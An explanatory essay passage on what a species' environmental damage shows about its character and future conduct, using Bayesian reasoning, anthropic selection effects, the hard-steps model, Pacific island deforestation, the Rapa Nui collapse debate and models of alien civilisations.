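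The damage alone barely separates the hypotheses, because all three kinds of species would probably have caused it. Continuing the damage is much stronger evidence against ignorance, since an indifferent species is nine times as likely to continue as one that has only just found out. But it does little to separate indifference from a failure to coordinate. The likelihood ratio of indifference to a failure to coordinate is 0.95/0.9 for the damage and 0.9/0.7 for its continuation, which multiply to only about 1.4. An observer who initially thought indifference three times as likely as a failure to coordinate would now think it about four times as likely, mostly because of the starting assumption.

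Successive years of damage aren't independent evidence. A species that had no way to enforce an agreement last year probably has no way this year either, so the twentieth year of failure adds very little to the nineteenth. Multiplying the odds by 0.9/0.7 for every year would therefore overstate the evidence for indifference, making it about 150 times as likely as a failure to coordinate after twenty years.

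The observer can use the same figures to forecast what the species will do if it discovers another harm of the same kind, with the same sort of remedy. The chance that it will carry on regardless is the average of 0.9, 0.1 and 0.7, weighted by the observer's final beliefs, which is about 78 per cent. So the observer can be fairly confident that the damage will continue while remaining very unsure whether the species is callous.

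### Telling indifference from a failure to coordinate

The best evidence would come from a harm that each member can stop causing alone, with little sacrifice and no benefit to itself. Suppose a paint that most members use on their houses kills a kind of moth, and a harmless paint costs slightly more. Members could switch paints without a treaty. Assume the probability that most of them would switch is 0.8 for a caring species and 0.2 for an indifferent one. If most members of the species in the table switched, the probability that it is indifferent would fall from 0.55 to 0.23. If they didn't, it would rise to 0.83.

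Agreements are weaker evidence of care for nature than they seem. The ten households beside the wood all used it, so they could all have voted for a fine out of self-interest. Saving the ozone layer also benefited the people who paid for it. A rule that protected something its makers had no use for, such as the moth, would be better evidence that they cared.

Factory farming comes close to the test for humans, since a shopper can stop buying cheap chicken without waiting for anyone else. Most people who could easily stop don't, which suggests indifference, at least to chickens. But some may sincerely believe that one purchase makes no difference. Many of the same people also feed garden birds or give money to protect distant forests. Humans seem to care about some creatures and not others, which the three hypotheses don't allow for.

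They also treat the species as uniform. An observer should look at who opposes institutions that would make coordination possible. Members who want to protect the habitat but can't do it alone should welcome a workable rule. The companies that formed the Global Climate Coalition spent money to prevent one, so they can't easily blame a failure to coordinate, even if their customers can.

### Power, circumstances and baselines

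A species with stone tools may leave its habitat almost untouched because it can't do much else. If an indifferent species at that stage would have a clean record with probability 0.95 and a caring one with probability 0.97, the record tells the observer almost nothing. With bulldozers and chemical works, the indifferent species might keep a clean record with probability 0.05, while a caring, well-informed and well-organised one might manage it with probability 0.9. The likelihood ratio is now 18. Restraint is good evidence of character only in a species that could have done otherwise. (The hunters of the ice age are a reminder that spears can be enough to do great damage, given a few thousand years.)

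Power also distorts comparisons between species that have both done harm. Suppose one species uses 2 units of energy a year and does 10 units of damage, while another uses 100 and does 100. The second does ten times as much damage in total but one-fifth as much per unit of energy. If the first species used as much energy as the second and kept its habits, it would do 500 units of damage. An observer should therefore worry more about the second species' planet this year, but also trust that species more with a new source of energy.

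Svoboda runs into this problem when he argues against moral progress. He says a society may give up slavery and then threaten civilians with nuclear weapons, and that if anything matters are worse now because humans have a greater capacity for atrocities. That greater capacity is a good reason to expect worse harms, but it isn't evidence that people have become worse, or even that they have failed to improve, because a somewhat kinder species with nuclear weapons can still be more dangerous than a crueller one with swords.

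Circumstances can mislead an observer in the same way. If identical species lived on two planets, one with thick seams of coal under a cloudy sky and the other with no coal and fierce sunshine, their records would differ greatly. To find out how much of a record comes from the species itself, an observer needs to see the species under different conditions. This matters a great deal for the premise that past damage predicts what a species will do elsewhere and with more power, since a new planet and new technology are different conditions. Svoboda accepts that the facts behind his forecast could have been different. If averting ecological catastrophe had been in people's immediate self-interest, he says, even our "morally unserious species" might have done it.

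The right baseline depends on the kind of judgement. For a moral verdict, it may be the state of the habitat when the species learned what it was doing. For a forecast, the recent trend matters more than any single starting point. If two planets both have 60 units of forest today, but one had 30 a century ago and the other had 90 ten years ago, we should expect different conduct from their inhabitants.

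### The cyanobacteria

Cyanobacteria, microbes that live by photosynthesis and give off oxygen as waste, caused some of the greatest changes any organism has made to the Earth. For a long time, iron and volcanic gases absorbed most of the oxygen. Then, about 2.4 billion years ago, it began to build up in the air, which geologists call the Great Oxidation Event. Oxygen was poisonous to many of the microbes then alive. It may also have removed enough methane, a greenhouse gas, to help freeze much of the planet. Nobody knows how many kinds of microbe died out, because they left so few fossils.

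Humans have changed the atmosphere's chemistry far less than cyanobacteria did. Humans have raised carbon dioxide by about 0.015 per cent of the air, whereas oxygen rose from almost nothing to 21 per cent, though this took much longer and algae and plants later contributed. A distant astronomer could easily detect the oxygen. But cyanobacteria have no minds, so they had no intentions to compare with the result, and they couldn't have learned about the poisoning or decided to stop. Baum and colleagues say more generally that a non-sentient species may seem to act in its own interest, but that it is inappropriate to attribute intent to it.

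An observer who saw cyanobacteria releasing oxygen 2.4 billion years ago could have correctly predicted that they would still be doing it today. A large environmental impact can therefore support a confident prediction about what a species will do without justifying a moral judgment of it. The impact is evidence of intelligence only if the observer can also see the species respond to what it learns.

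Whether the oxygen counts as damage is debatable. It was a disaster for the microbes it poisoned, but animals couldn't exist without it. Svoboda includes the event in a short list of actual catastrophes, along with the extinction that killed the dinosaurs. He answers the objection that life recovered by saying that every catastrophe is a catastrophe for somebody or something in particular. The extinction was terrible for the dinosaurs, even if mammals benefited. That seems right, but it means that an observer can't measure damage to "the habitat" without deciding whose habitat to count.

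### Forecasts about expansion

The most drastic use of past damage as a forecast is a scenario from Baum and colleagues in which extraterrestrials who value all civilisations destroy humanity before it can spread. Humanity's present weakness wouldn't reassure them, since it may be temporary. The article also describes extraterrestrials who value ecosystems and would destroy humans to save the rest of life on Earth. They would need a much less ambitious forecast, because they would only have to expect humans to keep treating Earth as they do now.

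The first scenario fits awkwardly with another idea in the same article, that rapid growth may be unsustainable on a galactic scale. This would help explain why no fast-growing civilisation has reached Earth. But if such civilisations tend to collapse, the extraterrestrials could wait for humanity to collapse too. Baum and colleagues supply a possible answer when they consider a civilisation that recovers from one collapse and could consume the Earth's resources before the next. Waiting would be safe only if humanity collapsed before it reached anyone else.

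They expect a sustainable species to be less dangerous, unless it expands at the fastest rate it can sustain and consumes everything it finds on the way. They also distinguish people who protect an ecosystem because they need it from people who protect it for its own sake. A species with the first motive might look after its home well and still strip another planet that it didn't need to live on. So a good record at home, like a bad one, is uncertain evidence about conduct elsewhere.

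The physicist Adrian Kent (2011), in *Too Damned Quiet?*, discusses the suggestion that humans show their peaceful intentions by openly sending messages into space, and doubts that anyone should believe it. If humans found a weaker species on a planet rich in resources, he expects that their leaders would profess noble intentions and many people would sincerely agree, but he thinks it would be "rash to bet against our colonising and exploiting the planet" eventually. This is an argument for judging a species by its impact, and it doesn't depend on hypocrisy. Intentions are a poor guide here because they are mixed and changeable, and because the people with good ones may not be in charge in a hundred years.

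Kent also suggests that neighbours might attack a species for a reason unrelated to its character. If predators roam the galaxy, a species with a powerful transmitter may draw them to the neighbourhood, and a frightened neighbour might silence it first. Kent offers this as one possible explanation of why we see no aliens, and admits that it may be wrong.

He suspects that any species in control of significant resources will still have a strong urge to live and multiply, because it evolved by competing for them. The astronomer Milan Ćirković (2008) disagrees in *Against the Empire*. He argues that natural selection gives living things the habit of filling every available space, and that an advanced civilisation may leave natural selection behind, for instance if its members become minds running on computers. With no genes to pass on and little need for territory, they might concentrate on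 using resources efficiently and stay close to home. He calls this the "city-state" model and contrasts it with the "empire-state" model that most forecasters assume.

Ćirković supports the model with human history, in which he counts no more than two dozen imperial powers and a great many city-states. He concedes that these are his weakest arguments, but says history is just as weak a basis for the opposite conclusion. His better point is that anyone making a forecast has to say which motives caused the past behaviour and whether those motives will survive. If humans cleared forests mainly to feed growing families, descendants who don't eat or breed might stop, but if humans wanted more of whatever was valuable, those descendants may want more computing power. Even a city-state would damage its surroundings, since Ćirković's version typically uses the resources of its whole planetary system.

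### Ecological pessimism

Svoboda's ecological pessimism is a forecast about humans, based on two observations. Catastrophe is likely unless humans respond quickly and seriously to the various ecological crises, and their response has been neither quick nor serious and will probably stay that way. He assumes that the future will resemble the past unless there is a clear reason to think otherwise, and concludes that the burden of proof is on the optimist.

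Predicting that the future will resemble the past is a sensible way to begin, but it is ambiguous when the past includes both the ozone treaty and the failure to control carbon dioxide. Svoboda replies that the treaty is remarkable because such successes are so rare. He grants that younger generations might care more, but says they will inherit their predecessors' emissions and that any movement for drastic change would meet brutal opposition. Avoiding catastrophe also takes many generations, and none can make earlier ones cooperate, so each can leave the next without the means to finish the job. Even a species whose members all cared would face this problem, so it strengthens his forecast without making his moral verdict harsher.

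A more technical objection is that nobody knows the relevant probabilities. Studies disagree, for example, about how likely the Atlantic's main system of currents is to shut down. Svoboda answers that he needn't say which catastrophe will happen, only that at least one probably will. If there were ten independent dangers, each with a 7 per cent chance, the chance of at least one would be 52 per cent. But if all ten happened together or not at all, it would be only 7 per cent. Since the same governments and habits lie behind many of the dangers, the true figure would probably be somewhere in between.

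Svoboda also relies on time, over centuries or millennia. He compares the situation to rolling dice until a bad roll comes up. The long timescale makes his forecast more likely to come true but less informative about the species. Suppose a careful species runs a 0.1 per cent risk of catastrophe each year and a careless one runs 0.5 per cent.

| Period | Careful species has a catastrophe | Careless species has a catastrophe |
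|---|---|---|
| 100 years | 10% | 39% |
| 1,000 years | 63% | 99% |
| 5,000 years | 99% | Almost 100% |

A catastrophe within a century would be about four times as likely for the careless species as for the other. Over five thousand years, the two forecasts are practically the same. A pessimist therefore needs to specify a period to make a claim about human behavior and not just about the length of time involved.

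The vagueness does help Svoboda against the charge of alarmism. An alarmist exaggerates a danger, usually one that is about to arrive, and Svoboda thinks catastrophe is more likely in the distant future than in the next decade. He is less worried by the objection that pessimism discourages people from acting. He says that is a question for psychologists, and that a discouraging belief can still be true. A pessimist still has plenty of reasons to act. Cutting the probability of a catastrophe from 0.9 to 0.6 is well worth doing, even though the catastrophe would still be likely, and five degrees of warming would be much worse than two.

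He puts less faith in technology. The most hopeful climate projections rely on removing huge amounts of carbon dioxide from the air, and he doubts both that this can be done and that politicians would pay for it if it could. His second doubt is the stronger one. New machines change what a species can do, but an observer who has watched it neglect cheap remedies has reason to wonder whether it will use expensive ones.

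### Few people want harm for its own sake

The philosopher William MacAskill is more hopeful. In a 2022 interview with the careers advice organisation 80,000 Hours, he argued that some people systematically pursue good things because they are good, while very few pursue bad things because they are bad. He can imagine people deliberating for a long time and then setting out to create the best world they can, but finds it much harder to imagine everyone getting together to create the worst. He therefore thinks the value of the future leans towards the good, though he calls the available arguments on the question pretty weak evidence.

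MacAskill is probably right about motives, but damage to a habitat rarely requires bad ones. In the same 80,000 Hours interview, he says that many people act out of self-interest and cause harm as a side effect. The table of hypotheses at the start doesn't include a species that wants to ruin its habitat, so his argument doesn't change the table's figures. Destroying something is also often easier than creating it. A person with a match can burn down a wood in an afternoon that others spent a century planting, so good motives have to be much more common than careless ones to offset the damage.

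His argument does count against the gloomiest forecasts, since it makes a species like the spiteful one with the dirty fuel seem unlikely. MacAskill also expects most future beings to be agents, able to make plans and improve their own lives, unlike the animals in factory farms today. If so, fewer of them would be helpless against the side effects of what others do. That depends on the powerful not creating or keeping large numbers of beings that can't look after themselves, and factory farming is a discouraging precedent.

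*A typology of s-risks* (Baumann, 2018) explains how terrible outcomes could arise without malice. An s-risk is a risk of suffering on an astronomical scale, far beyond anything that exists now. Baumann calls an s-risk "incidental" when the suffering is a by-product of an efficient way to achieve something else. Those responsible may be indifferent to the suffering, or they may prefer an alternative without it but be unwilling to make the sacrifices it requires. He illustrates the mechanism with factory farming, where the cheapest way to produce meat happens to make the animals miserable. People who would gladly eat equally cheap meat from happy animals still keep the system going.

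This largely removes the comfort in MacAskill's asymmetry. Learning that a species means no harm rules out what Baumann calls "agential" risks, in which someone wants others to suffer, but not incidental ones. Even agential risks can't be dismissed just because sadists are rare. Baumann cites Hitler and Stalin as evidence of what a few malevolent people can do once they have power. He presents his scenarios as informed guesses and doesn't estimate how likely they are, so they show that disaster is possible despite good intentions, but not that it is probable.

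One of Baumann's examples poses a problem for judging a species by the state of its habitat. If humans made barren planets habitable and filled them with wildlife, an observer counting species and forests would record a great improvement. But wild animals suffer from hunger, disease and predators, and Baumann would class the spread of that suffering as an incidental s-risk. A species could therefore score very well on environmental impact while multiplying suffering, which matters far more on his view.

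### Two ways to be wrong

An observer who has to act on an uncertain judgement can make two mistakes: condemning a species that is harmless or trusting one that is dangerous. Let *p* be the probability that the species is dangerous, *W* the cost of wrongly condemning it and *T* the cost of wrongly trusting it. Condemning it has the lower expected cost when

*p* > *W* / (*W* + *T*)

The eighteenth-century jurist William Blackstone wrote that it is better for ten guilty people to escape than for one innocent person to suffer. If we apply his ratio to a moral verdict, replacing danger with guilt, *W* is ten times *T*, and the observer should be about 91 per cent sure before condemning. The table gives the indifferent species a probability of only 55 per cent, so by that standard the observer should withhold blame. Many people would accept a lower standard for a verdict that carries no punishment,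 but 55 per cent is still weak grounds for calling a whole species callous.

The calculation is very different for extraterrestrials considering a pre-emptive strike. Suppose they believe that a dangerous humanity would destroy ten other civilisations, while a strike would destroy only one. *T* is now ten times *W*, and they should attack if *p* is above about 9 per cent. The 78 per cent forecast from the table covers only continued damage at home. To threaten anyone else, humans would also have to reach another inhabited planet and overpower whoever lived there. Nobody knows the chance of that. If it is 5 per cent, *p* is about 4 per cent and the extraterrestrials should hold off. If it is 20 per cent, *p* is about 16 per cent and they should strike.

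We should be suspicious of the assumptions behind a calculation that can justify destroying a civilisation on a guess of that kind. It treats the lost civilisations as interchangeable and gives the observer only two choices. Ćirković mentions a proposal that established civilisations might contain a would-be empire without destroying it. They could also watch for longer, or send a warning and see what happened. Waiting is risky because a growing species becomes harder to stop, but an attack can't be undone. Kent notes that a species that wipes out a conspicuous neighbour may also reveal itself to something more powerful.

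On Earth, people who distrust their own species have milder remedies, and many of these work whether or not the people doing the damage care about it. For example, a village can fine households for cutting firewood without first finding out which ones care about the woods. The fine deters an indifferent household, and it protects a caring one from being the only household that leaves the trees alone.

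## What one planet's history can show

Humanity's past treatment of its environment helps predict what humans will do next century, because those humans will inherit today's bodies, governments and power stations. It is much weaker evidence that technological species in general ruin their habitats. Human history includes thousands of harvests, fisheries and treaties, but they all belong to one species, so they count as a single case for the wider conclusion.

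Suppose an observer doesn't know what share of technological species badly damage their planets, and treats every share from 0 to 100 per cent as equally likely. The chance that most of them do is then 50 per cent. If one species picked at random turns out to be destructive, the chance rises to 75 per cent. Suppose another observer starts by estimating that 10 per cent of species are destructive, and holds that estimate as firmly as if it came from ten known species. The same discovery would raise it only to about 18 per cent. With one case, the conclusion depends mostly on the starting assumption, which statisticians call the prior.

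### The reference class problem

An insurer assessing a forty-year-old who smokes and climbs mountains could look up the death rate for forty-year-olds, smokers or climbers, and would get a different answer each time. Philosophers call this the reference class problem. The same problem arises for humans, who are technological animals, social primates and burners of fossil fuel, because each description suggests a different comparison. The insurer has good records for every class, but there is only one known technological species.

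Brewer, Lewis and Goodman (2026), in *On the foundations of anthropic reasoning*, argue that part of the problem is only apparent. They imagine Alice, who has spent her life in a jail cell and knows that she was born in Wales, but not how many people live there or in the United States. If she starts by treating every split of the two populations as equally likely, her own birth makes it 75 per cent likely that Wales has more people. Her reasoning is correct, even though the United States actually has far more people. According to Brewer and colleagues, Alice can compare herself with the people of the two countries or of the whole world and get the same answer, as long as she asks about proportions and the group includes everyone her question covers. Her calculation is then consistent, but it can still mislead her if she is an unusual case.

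Humanity may not be a typical intelligent species if destructive species tend to have larger populations. Suppose 90 species do little damage to their planets and have 10 million members each, while 10 destructive species have 10 billion members each. Only a tenth of the species are destructive, but they contain 99 per cent of the individuals, so almost everyone who wonders about the question belongs to a destructive species. Brewer and colleagues argue similarly that humans may live beside a Sun-like star because such stars produce more individuals, not because they produce more civilisations. If destructive species are usually this much larger, learning that humans are one of them should barely raise the first observer's 50 per cent.

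### Surviving long enough to ask

Only a species that still exists has members who can look back over its history, so they will always find that it has survived so far, however rare survival is. This selection effect seems to make humanity's survival worthless as evidence that technological species usually last.

Whether a species' survival is evidence about the odds of surviving depends on the reference class, meaning which individuals we count. Imagine a million planets on which a species gains the power to destroy itself. Each species has an early generation, which lives during the danger, and, if it survives, a later generation of the same size. On a hopeful hypothesis 90 per cent of species survive, and on a bleak one only 0.1 per cent do. If we count only the later generations, everyone sees a record of survival on both hypotheses, so their survival isn't evidence for either. If we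 count the early generations too, 47 per cent of all individuals live after the danger on the hopeful hypothesis, but only about 0.1 per cent do on the bleak one. Living after the danger is then strong evidence for the hopeful hypothesis.

Brewer and colleagues' rule seems to favour the wider count, because the question concerns every species that faced the danger. Someone in 1945 could have wondered whether humans would last until 2026, so their survival is weak evidence that the risk is low. A species with a 1 per cent risk of destroying itself each year has a 45 per cent chance of lasting 80 years, while one with a 0.1 per cent risk has a 92 per cent chance, so the likelihood ratio in favour of the lower risk is only about 2. Ecological collapse may also take much longer than 80 years.

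The selection effect is much harder to escape for events that had to happen before anyone could ask about them. Humans could have asked these questions from a cleaner planet, so the environmental damage they find is real information. The effect still hides the most extreme cases, because no species can find in its own past a disaster that killed all its members. Even a long and detailed history is therefore missing the case that an observer would most like to study.

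### How soon life began

Researchers have studied the limits of a single case most carefully in connection with the origin of life. Life appeared on Earth within a few hundred million years of the planet becoming habitable, which suggests that it starts easily. Spiegel and Turner (2011), in *Bayesian analysis of the astrobiological implications of life's early emergence on Earth*, tested that inference. They assumed that life has a fixed chance λ of starting in any given period on a suitable planet, so the probability that it has started after a time *t* is

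1 − e^(−λ*t*)

They then allowed for the selection effect. Evolution took nearly four billion years to get from the first organisms to creatures that could ask about them. It may always take about that long, in which case life on a planet of Earth's age must have started early for anyone to be there to notice.

The strength of the evidence that life starts at a high rate rather than a very low one is roughly the time life had to start, if observers were to exist by now, divided by the longest it could actually have taken. An optimistic reading of the fossils gives 3 billion and 0.2 billion years, a ratio of 15. A conservative reading gives 0.9 billion and 0.8 billion years, a ratio of about 1.1. By one common convention, a ratio below 10 is not strong evidence.

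Even with the optimistic dates, the conclusion depended heavily on the prior. The table gives the probability that life starts less than once per billion years on average, under three priors that each allow rates up to 1,000 per billion years.

| What the observer treats as equally likely | Before the evidence | After the evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Every rate | 0.1% | Almost unchanged |
| Every order of magnitude of the rate | 50% | 12% |
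| Every average waiting time | 99.9% | Almost unchanged |

All three priors can sound neutral. Spiegel and Turner preferred the middle one. An earlier study had reported with confidence that life is common, and they traced this finding to an unstated prior similar to the first.

The evidence has since become stronger. Kipping (2020), in *An Objective Bayesian Analysis of Life's Early Start and Our Late Arrival*, treated the time that intelligence needs to evolve as another unknown and compared a fast origin of life directly with a slow one. When life starts early enough, the odds in favour of a fast origin are at least

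*T* / 2*t*

where *T* is the length of time for which Earth can support creatures like us, about 5.3 billion years, and *t* is the time before the first evidence of life. Undisputed fossils put *t* at 0.94 billion years, so the minimum odds are 2.8 to 1. Disputed traces of carbon raise them to 8.7 to 1. In 2024 other researchers dated the last common ancestor of all living things to 4.2 billion years ago. With that date, the odds reach 13 to 1 in Kipping (2025), in *Strong Evidence That Abiogenesis Is a Rapid Process on Earth Analogs*.

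These odds measure the strength of the evidence without using a prior, but drawing a conclusion from them requires one. A person who initially thought a fast origin 1,000 times less likely than a slow one should still think it 77 times less likely after seeing this evidence. Kipping also warns that the new date may turn out to be wrong and that conditions like Earth's may be rare.

The same methods reveal less about intelligence. In the 2020 analysis, Kipping put the odds at only 3 to 2 that intelligent observers would rarely reappear if Earth's history ran again, and drew no conclusion about how long civilisations last. Researchers can compare the date of life's origin with the planet's age, but they have no similar date for the end of a technological civilisation because they have never observed one ending.

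### Hard steps

In 1983 the physicist Brandon Carter noticed that humans had appeared about halfway through the Sun's stable life of ten billion years. If intelligence usually evolved much faster than stars age, humans should have appeared when the Earth was younger. If it usually took about as long as a star lasts, that would be an odd coincidence, because evolution and the burning of a star have no obvious connection. Carter concluded that intelligence usually takes far longer to evolve than stars last. It would then appear only on a few planets, by luck, and tend to appear late even there.

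He attributed the delay to one or two "hard steps". His later paper, *Five or six step scenario for evolution?* (2007), describes such a step as "against the odds within the allowed time". Other researchers have proposed longer lists. The most popular candidates are the origin of life, photosynthesis that releases oxygen, complex cells, animals and *Homo sapiens*. Each seems to have happened only once, and they are spaced fairly evenly through Earth's history, as the theory predicts.

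*A reassessment of the "hard-steps" model for the evolution of intelligent life* (Mills, Macalady and colleagues, 2024) offers a different explanation for the delay. Humans could not have lived on the early Earth because they need at least half of today's oxygen, and the air has reliably contained that much for only about the last 9 per cent of the planet's history. If each candidate step had to wait for suitable conditions and then happened fairly readily, humans would have arrived late without being unlikely.

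A step that seems to have happened once may have happened several times. For example, the ancestors of plants acquired the photosynthetic parts of their cells by absorbing bacteria more than a billion years ago. An amoeba called *Paulinella* did much the same thing separately about 100 million years ago, and biologists know of only three photosynthetic species of it. If those species had lived and died out a billion years earlier, we would probably not know about them. In other cases, the first species to take a step may have stopped others from taking it. Mills and colleagues mention that humans may have done this to Neanderthals and other relatives. If so, Earth has only one technological species partly because of what humans did.

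Mills and colleagues don't claim to have refuted Carter, and their account requires the environmental changes to have been likely too, which one planet can't show. The disagreement affects how many intelligent species there are to judge. If Carter is right, there may be no others within reach now, and a rule about technological species would apply to very few cases. There may be many others if Mills and colleagues are right, but we would still know nothing about how they behave.

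### Forests on the Pacific islands

One planet's history can still include something like repeated trials. For example, large mammals disappeared as people reached one land after another. The Pacific islands are a tidier example because related farming peoples settled them over about three thousand years, the islands differed greatly in climate and soil, and early European visitors recorded the state of the forests.

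Rolett and Diamond (2004), in *Environmental predictors of pre-European deforestation on Pacific islands*, used those records to score how much forest each island had lost and how much people had replaced with useful trees. Their sample was 69 islands, according to RNZ's *Deforestation played greater part in downfall of Easter Island culture* (2004). They compared the scores with nine features of the islands:

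| Feature | Islands with more of it tended to have |
|---|---|
| Rainfall, height, area | Less deforestation or replacement |
| Volcanic ash, dust from Asia, rough raised reef | Less deforestation or replacement |
| Distance from the equator, age, isolation | More deforestation, though distance from the equator went with less replacement |

Most of these have plausible explanations. Trees grow back faster where it is warm and wet, and ash and dust restore nutrients that old soils have lost. Raised reef is hard to walk on, let alone farm. People on remote islands could not easily leave or trade for what they lacked.

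University of Hawaiʻi at Mānoa's *UH Anthropologist Examines Deforestation Across the Pacific* reports that Necker, Nihoa and Easter Island were the most vulnerable in the model, and all three had lost their forests completely. Their settlers may have been no greedier or more careless than those elsewhere. Much the same behaviour could deforest one island but not another, just as identical species could have different environmental impacts on planets with and without coal.

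But 69 islands are not 69 independent trials. If one group of settlers invents a way of clearing land and its descendants take it to ten islands, the ten bare islands are largely one event repeated. Anthropologists call this Galton's problem. A standard formula shows how serious it can be. If *n* cases all resemble each other with a correlation of *r*, they are worth about

*n* / (1 + (*n* − 1)*r*)

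independent cases when estimating an average. With an invented correlation of 0.2, the 69 islands would be worth fewer than five.

*Cultural and Environmental Predictors of Pre-European Deforestation on Pacific Islands* (Atkinson, Coomber and colleagues, 2016) tested whether ancestry predicted deforestation at 80 locations on 67 islands, using the family tree of the islanders' languages as a record of their ancestry. More closely related peoples had more similar levels of deforestation, but they also tended to live near each other on similar islands. Once the researchers accounted for geography and environment, ancestry no longer predicted how much forest had been lost. Rainfall, elevation, isolation, distance from the equator and moderate volcanic ashfall together explained about 69 per cent of the variation in deforestation.

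Culture still affected how much forest was lost. Atkinson and colleagues found that irrigated farming was associated with more deforestation, although some researchers had expected it to spare the forest because it produces more food from less land. They suggest that the extra food may have supported more people, who then cleared more land. Climate may also have contributed. SMU's *Land use, fire, and climate contributed to deforestation on the Pacific Islands* questions the use of these islands as a parable in which people always ruin the places they settle.

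The islands are better evidence for predicting human behaviour than Galton's problem first suggests. They show that environment matters a great deal and that inherited custom constrains people less than one might expect. But they are nearly useless for predicting other species, because humans settled every one of them. Any appetite or blind spot that all humans share was present on all 69 islands, so comparing them can't reveal what a species without it would have done.

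### The dispute over Rapa Nui

The best-known of these islands is Easter Island, or Rapa Nui. Jared Diamond told the familiar version of its history in a 1995 article and in his book *Collapse* (2005). In this version, the settlers cut down a forest of giant palms to clear farmland, get fuel and move their stone statues. They then lacked the wood to build good canoes, and the soil washed away because there were no roots to hold it. The population, which may have reached 15,000 or more, fell sharply amid hunger and war before the first Dutch ships arrived in 1722. Many writers have treated the island as a small model of the Earth, since its people had nowhere else to go.

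Even in this version nobody meant to ruin the island. Rolett and Diamond write that the islanders "inadvertently" contributed to their own collapse.

Two studies in 2024 challenged the claim that a collapse happened. In *Nature*, Víctor Moreno-Mayar and colleagues analyzed the genomes of 15 islanders whose remains are in a Paris museum. A severe population crash reduces genetic diversity in later generations, and the researchers found no sign of one in the 1600s. In their reconstruction, the population grew steadily until the 1860s, when slave raiders from Peru carried off much of it and diseases from outside the island killed many of those who remained.

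For a study in *Science Advances*, Dylan Davis and colleagues used satellite images to map Easter Island's rock gardens, where farmers spread stones over the soil to keep it moist and fertile. The gardens covered about 0.76 square kilometres, less than a fifth of the smallest earlier estimate. The researchers calculated that the island could have fed about 3,000 people, roughly the number that Europeans found there. If that estimate is right, the island never had a much larger population that could have collapsed before Europeans arrived.

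Neither study is conclusive alone. Fifteen genomes can provide evidence against a severe crash but might not reveal a modest decline, and the islanders may have grown food in places that the satellite survey didn't include. But the two studies used very different methods, and both contradict the old story.

The island certainly lost its forest, although researchers disagree about how much of the loss was caused by people and how much by the rats they brought, which ate the palm nuts. An observer who judged the islanders by their trees would have recorded almost total destruction. If the 2024 studies are right, the islanders found a way to live on what was left, and the observer would have been wrong to predict that their society was about to destroy itself.

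### Equations for other civilisations

Since nobody has watched a civilisation on another planet, some astrophysicists have invented them. Frank, Carroll-Nellenback and colleagues (2018), in *The Anthropocene Generalized*, wrote equations for a population that grows by consuming a resource and, in doing so, damages the planet that supports it. Popular Science's *Could astrobiology research convince us to fight climate change?* explains that they varied how sensitive the planet was and how quickly the civilisation switched to a less harmful resource. The results fell into four patterns:

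- **Soft landing.** The population rises and levels off without a disaster.
- **Die-off.** It grows beyond what the planet can support, then falls to a much lower level.
- **Collapse without a switch.** It keeps using the harmful resource and falls to almost nothing.
- **Collapse despite a switch.** It changes to the better resource too late, and collapses anyway.

A later paper by some of the same researchers, Savitch, Frank and colleagues (2021), in *Triggering A Climate Change Dominated "Anthropocene*, groups the two kinds of collapse together. It also replaces the general resource with fuel that the civilisation burns, and its equations show how much depends on the assumptions. Burning fuel raises the birth rate, while warming raises the death rate in proportion to the square of the temperature change. The planet can feed at most *N*max people. When that limit is what holds births back,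 births and deaths balance at a population of

*N*max / (1 + (*W*/5)²)

where *W* is the warming in degrees Celsius and 5 is the amount the civilisation is assumed to tolerate. With five degrees of warming the planet supports half its maximum population, and with ten degrees a fifth.

This balance can't last, however. In the model, every living person adds carbon dioxide to the air and nothing removes it, so the temperature keeps rising for as long as anyone is left. The only permanent steady state is a planet with no civilisation. Savitch and colleagues wanted to know how easily a civilisation triggers dangerous warming, and they say they left its response for later work. Their result, that climate change cuts growth short under a wide range of starting conditions, therefore applies to civilisations that burn fuel and never react to the warming.

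The 2018 model does include a reaction, but the researchers chose its speed, so they could make a civilisation prudent or reckless by changing a number. Such a model can show what follows from recklessness, but not how common it is. The share of runs that end in collapse is also not an estimate of the share of real civilisations that collapse, unless the researchers happened to choose their numbers in the proportions found in nature. Frank told Scientific American that they weren't claiming any particular history would occur on any particular planet.

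The models also rely on Earth's history to be realistic. Savitch and colleagues adjusted their model until it matched human population and temperature since 1820. It matches well, but many different models could be made to fit one planet's history. The 2018 study drew partly on Easter Island as an example of collapse, and that example looks less secure since the 2024 findings.

Physics is a firmer basis for generalising than one planet's history. According to *Earth as a Hybrid Planet* (2017), the laws of thermodynamics hold everywhere, so any civilisation that uses a lot of energy must affect its planet. *Searching for Technosignatures* (2019) adds that growing energy use would eventually warm any planet, even without greenhouse gases, because the energy ends up as heat. These are good reasons to expect every such species to have an impact, but they don't show how large the impact will be,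 whether it will harm anything, or whether the species will stop in time. An observer would want to compare species on these points.

### The sustainability solution

Another attempt to generalise starts from the fact that we have seen no other intelligent species. Even slow ships could cross the galaxy in about 100 million years, and the galaxy is roughly a hundred times older than that. In 1950 the physicist Enrico Fermi asked where everybody was, and the puzzle became known as the Fermi paradox.

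In *The Sustainability Solution to the Fermi Paradox* (2009), Jacob Haqq-Misra and Seth Baum suggested that no civilisation may be able to sustain exponential growth for long enough to fill the galaxy. This is plausible because few habitats could withstand such growth. If a civilisation's energy use rises by 2 per cent a year, it will be seven times as high after a century and about 400 million times as high after a thousand years.

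Haqq-Misra and Baum note that this does not rule out civilisations that grow slowly, or ones that spread across part of the galaxy and then collapsed. These possibilities would support very different judgements of intelligent species, since the slow growers would be prudent and the others would have ended in ruins. But the galaxy would look empty from Earth in either case, as it would if intelligence almost never evolved or if the galaxy were full of Ćirković's frugal city-states.

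The silence may not need explaining. Mills and colleagues point out that most people who search for extraterrestrial intelligence aren't puzzled by their lack of success, because they have examined so little of the sky. The proposal also generalizes from Earth's experience of limits to all other civilizations. That is reasonable as a hypothesis, but the silence gives it little independent support, because so many rival hypotheses also predict silence.

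### What other planets could add

Finding a second origin of life would be valuable even if the only evidence were a microbe on Mars. Humans were bound to find life on their own planet, but not to find that it had also started elsewhere. Spiegel and Turner therefore conclude that a single independent example would be much stronger evidence that life is common than anything in Earth's history. Some people would find the discovery worrying because, if life starts easily and we still detect no other civilisations, whatever stops civilisations from spreading is more likely to lie ahead of us, in the stage humans have just reached.

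Telescopes could also test the hard-steps model. If Mills and colleagues are right, Earth-like planets should commonly have atmospheres like the young, middle-aged or modern Earth's, depending on their age, and signs of technology should be common on the older ones. If oxygen-producing life is a hard step, atmospheres like the young Earth's could be common, but the other two kinds would be rare.

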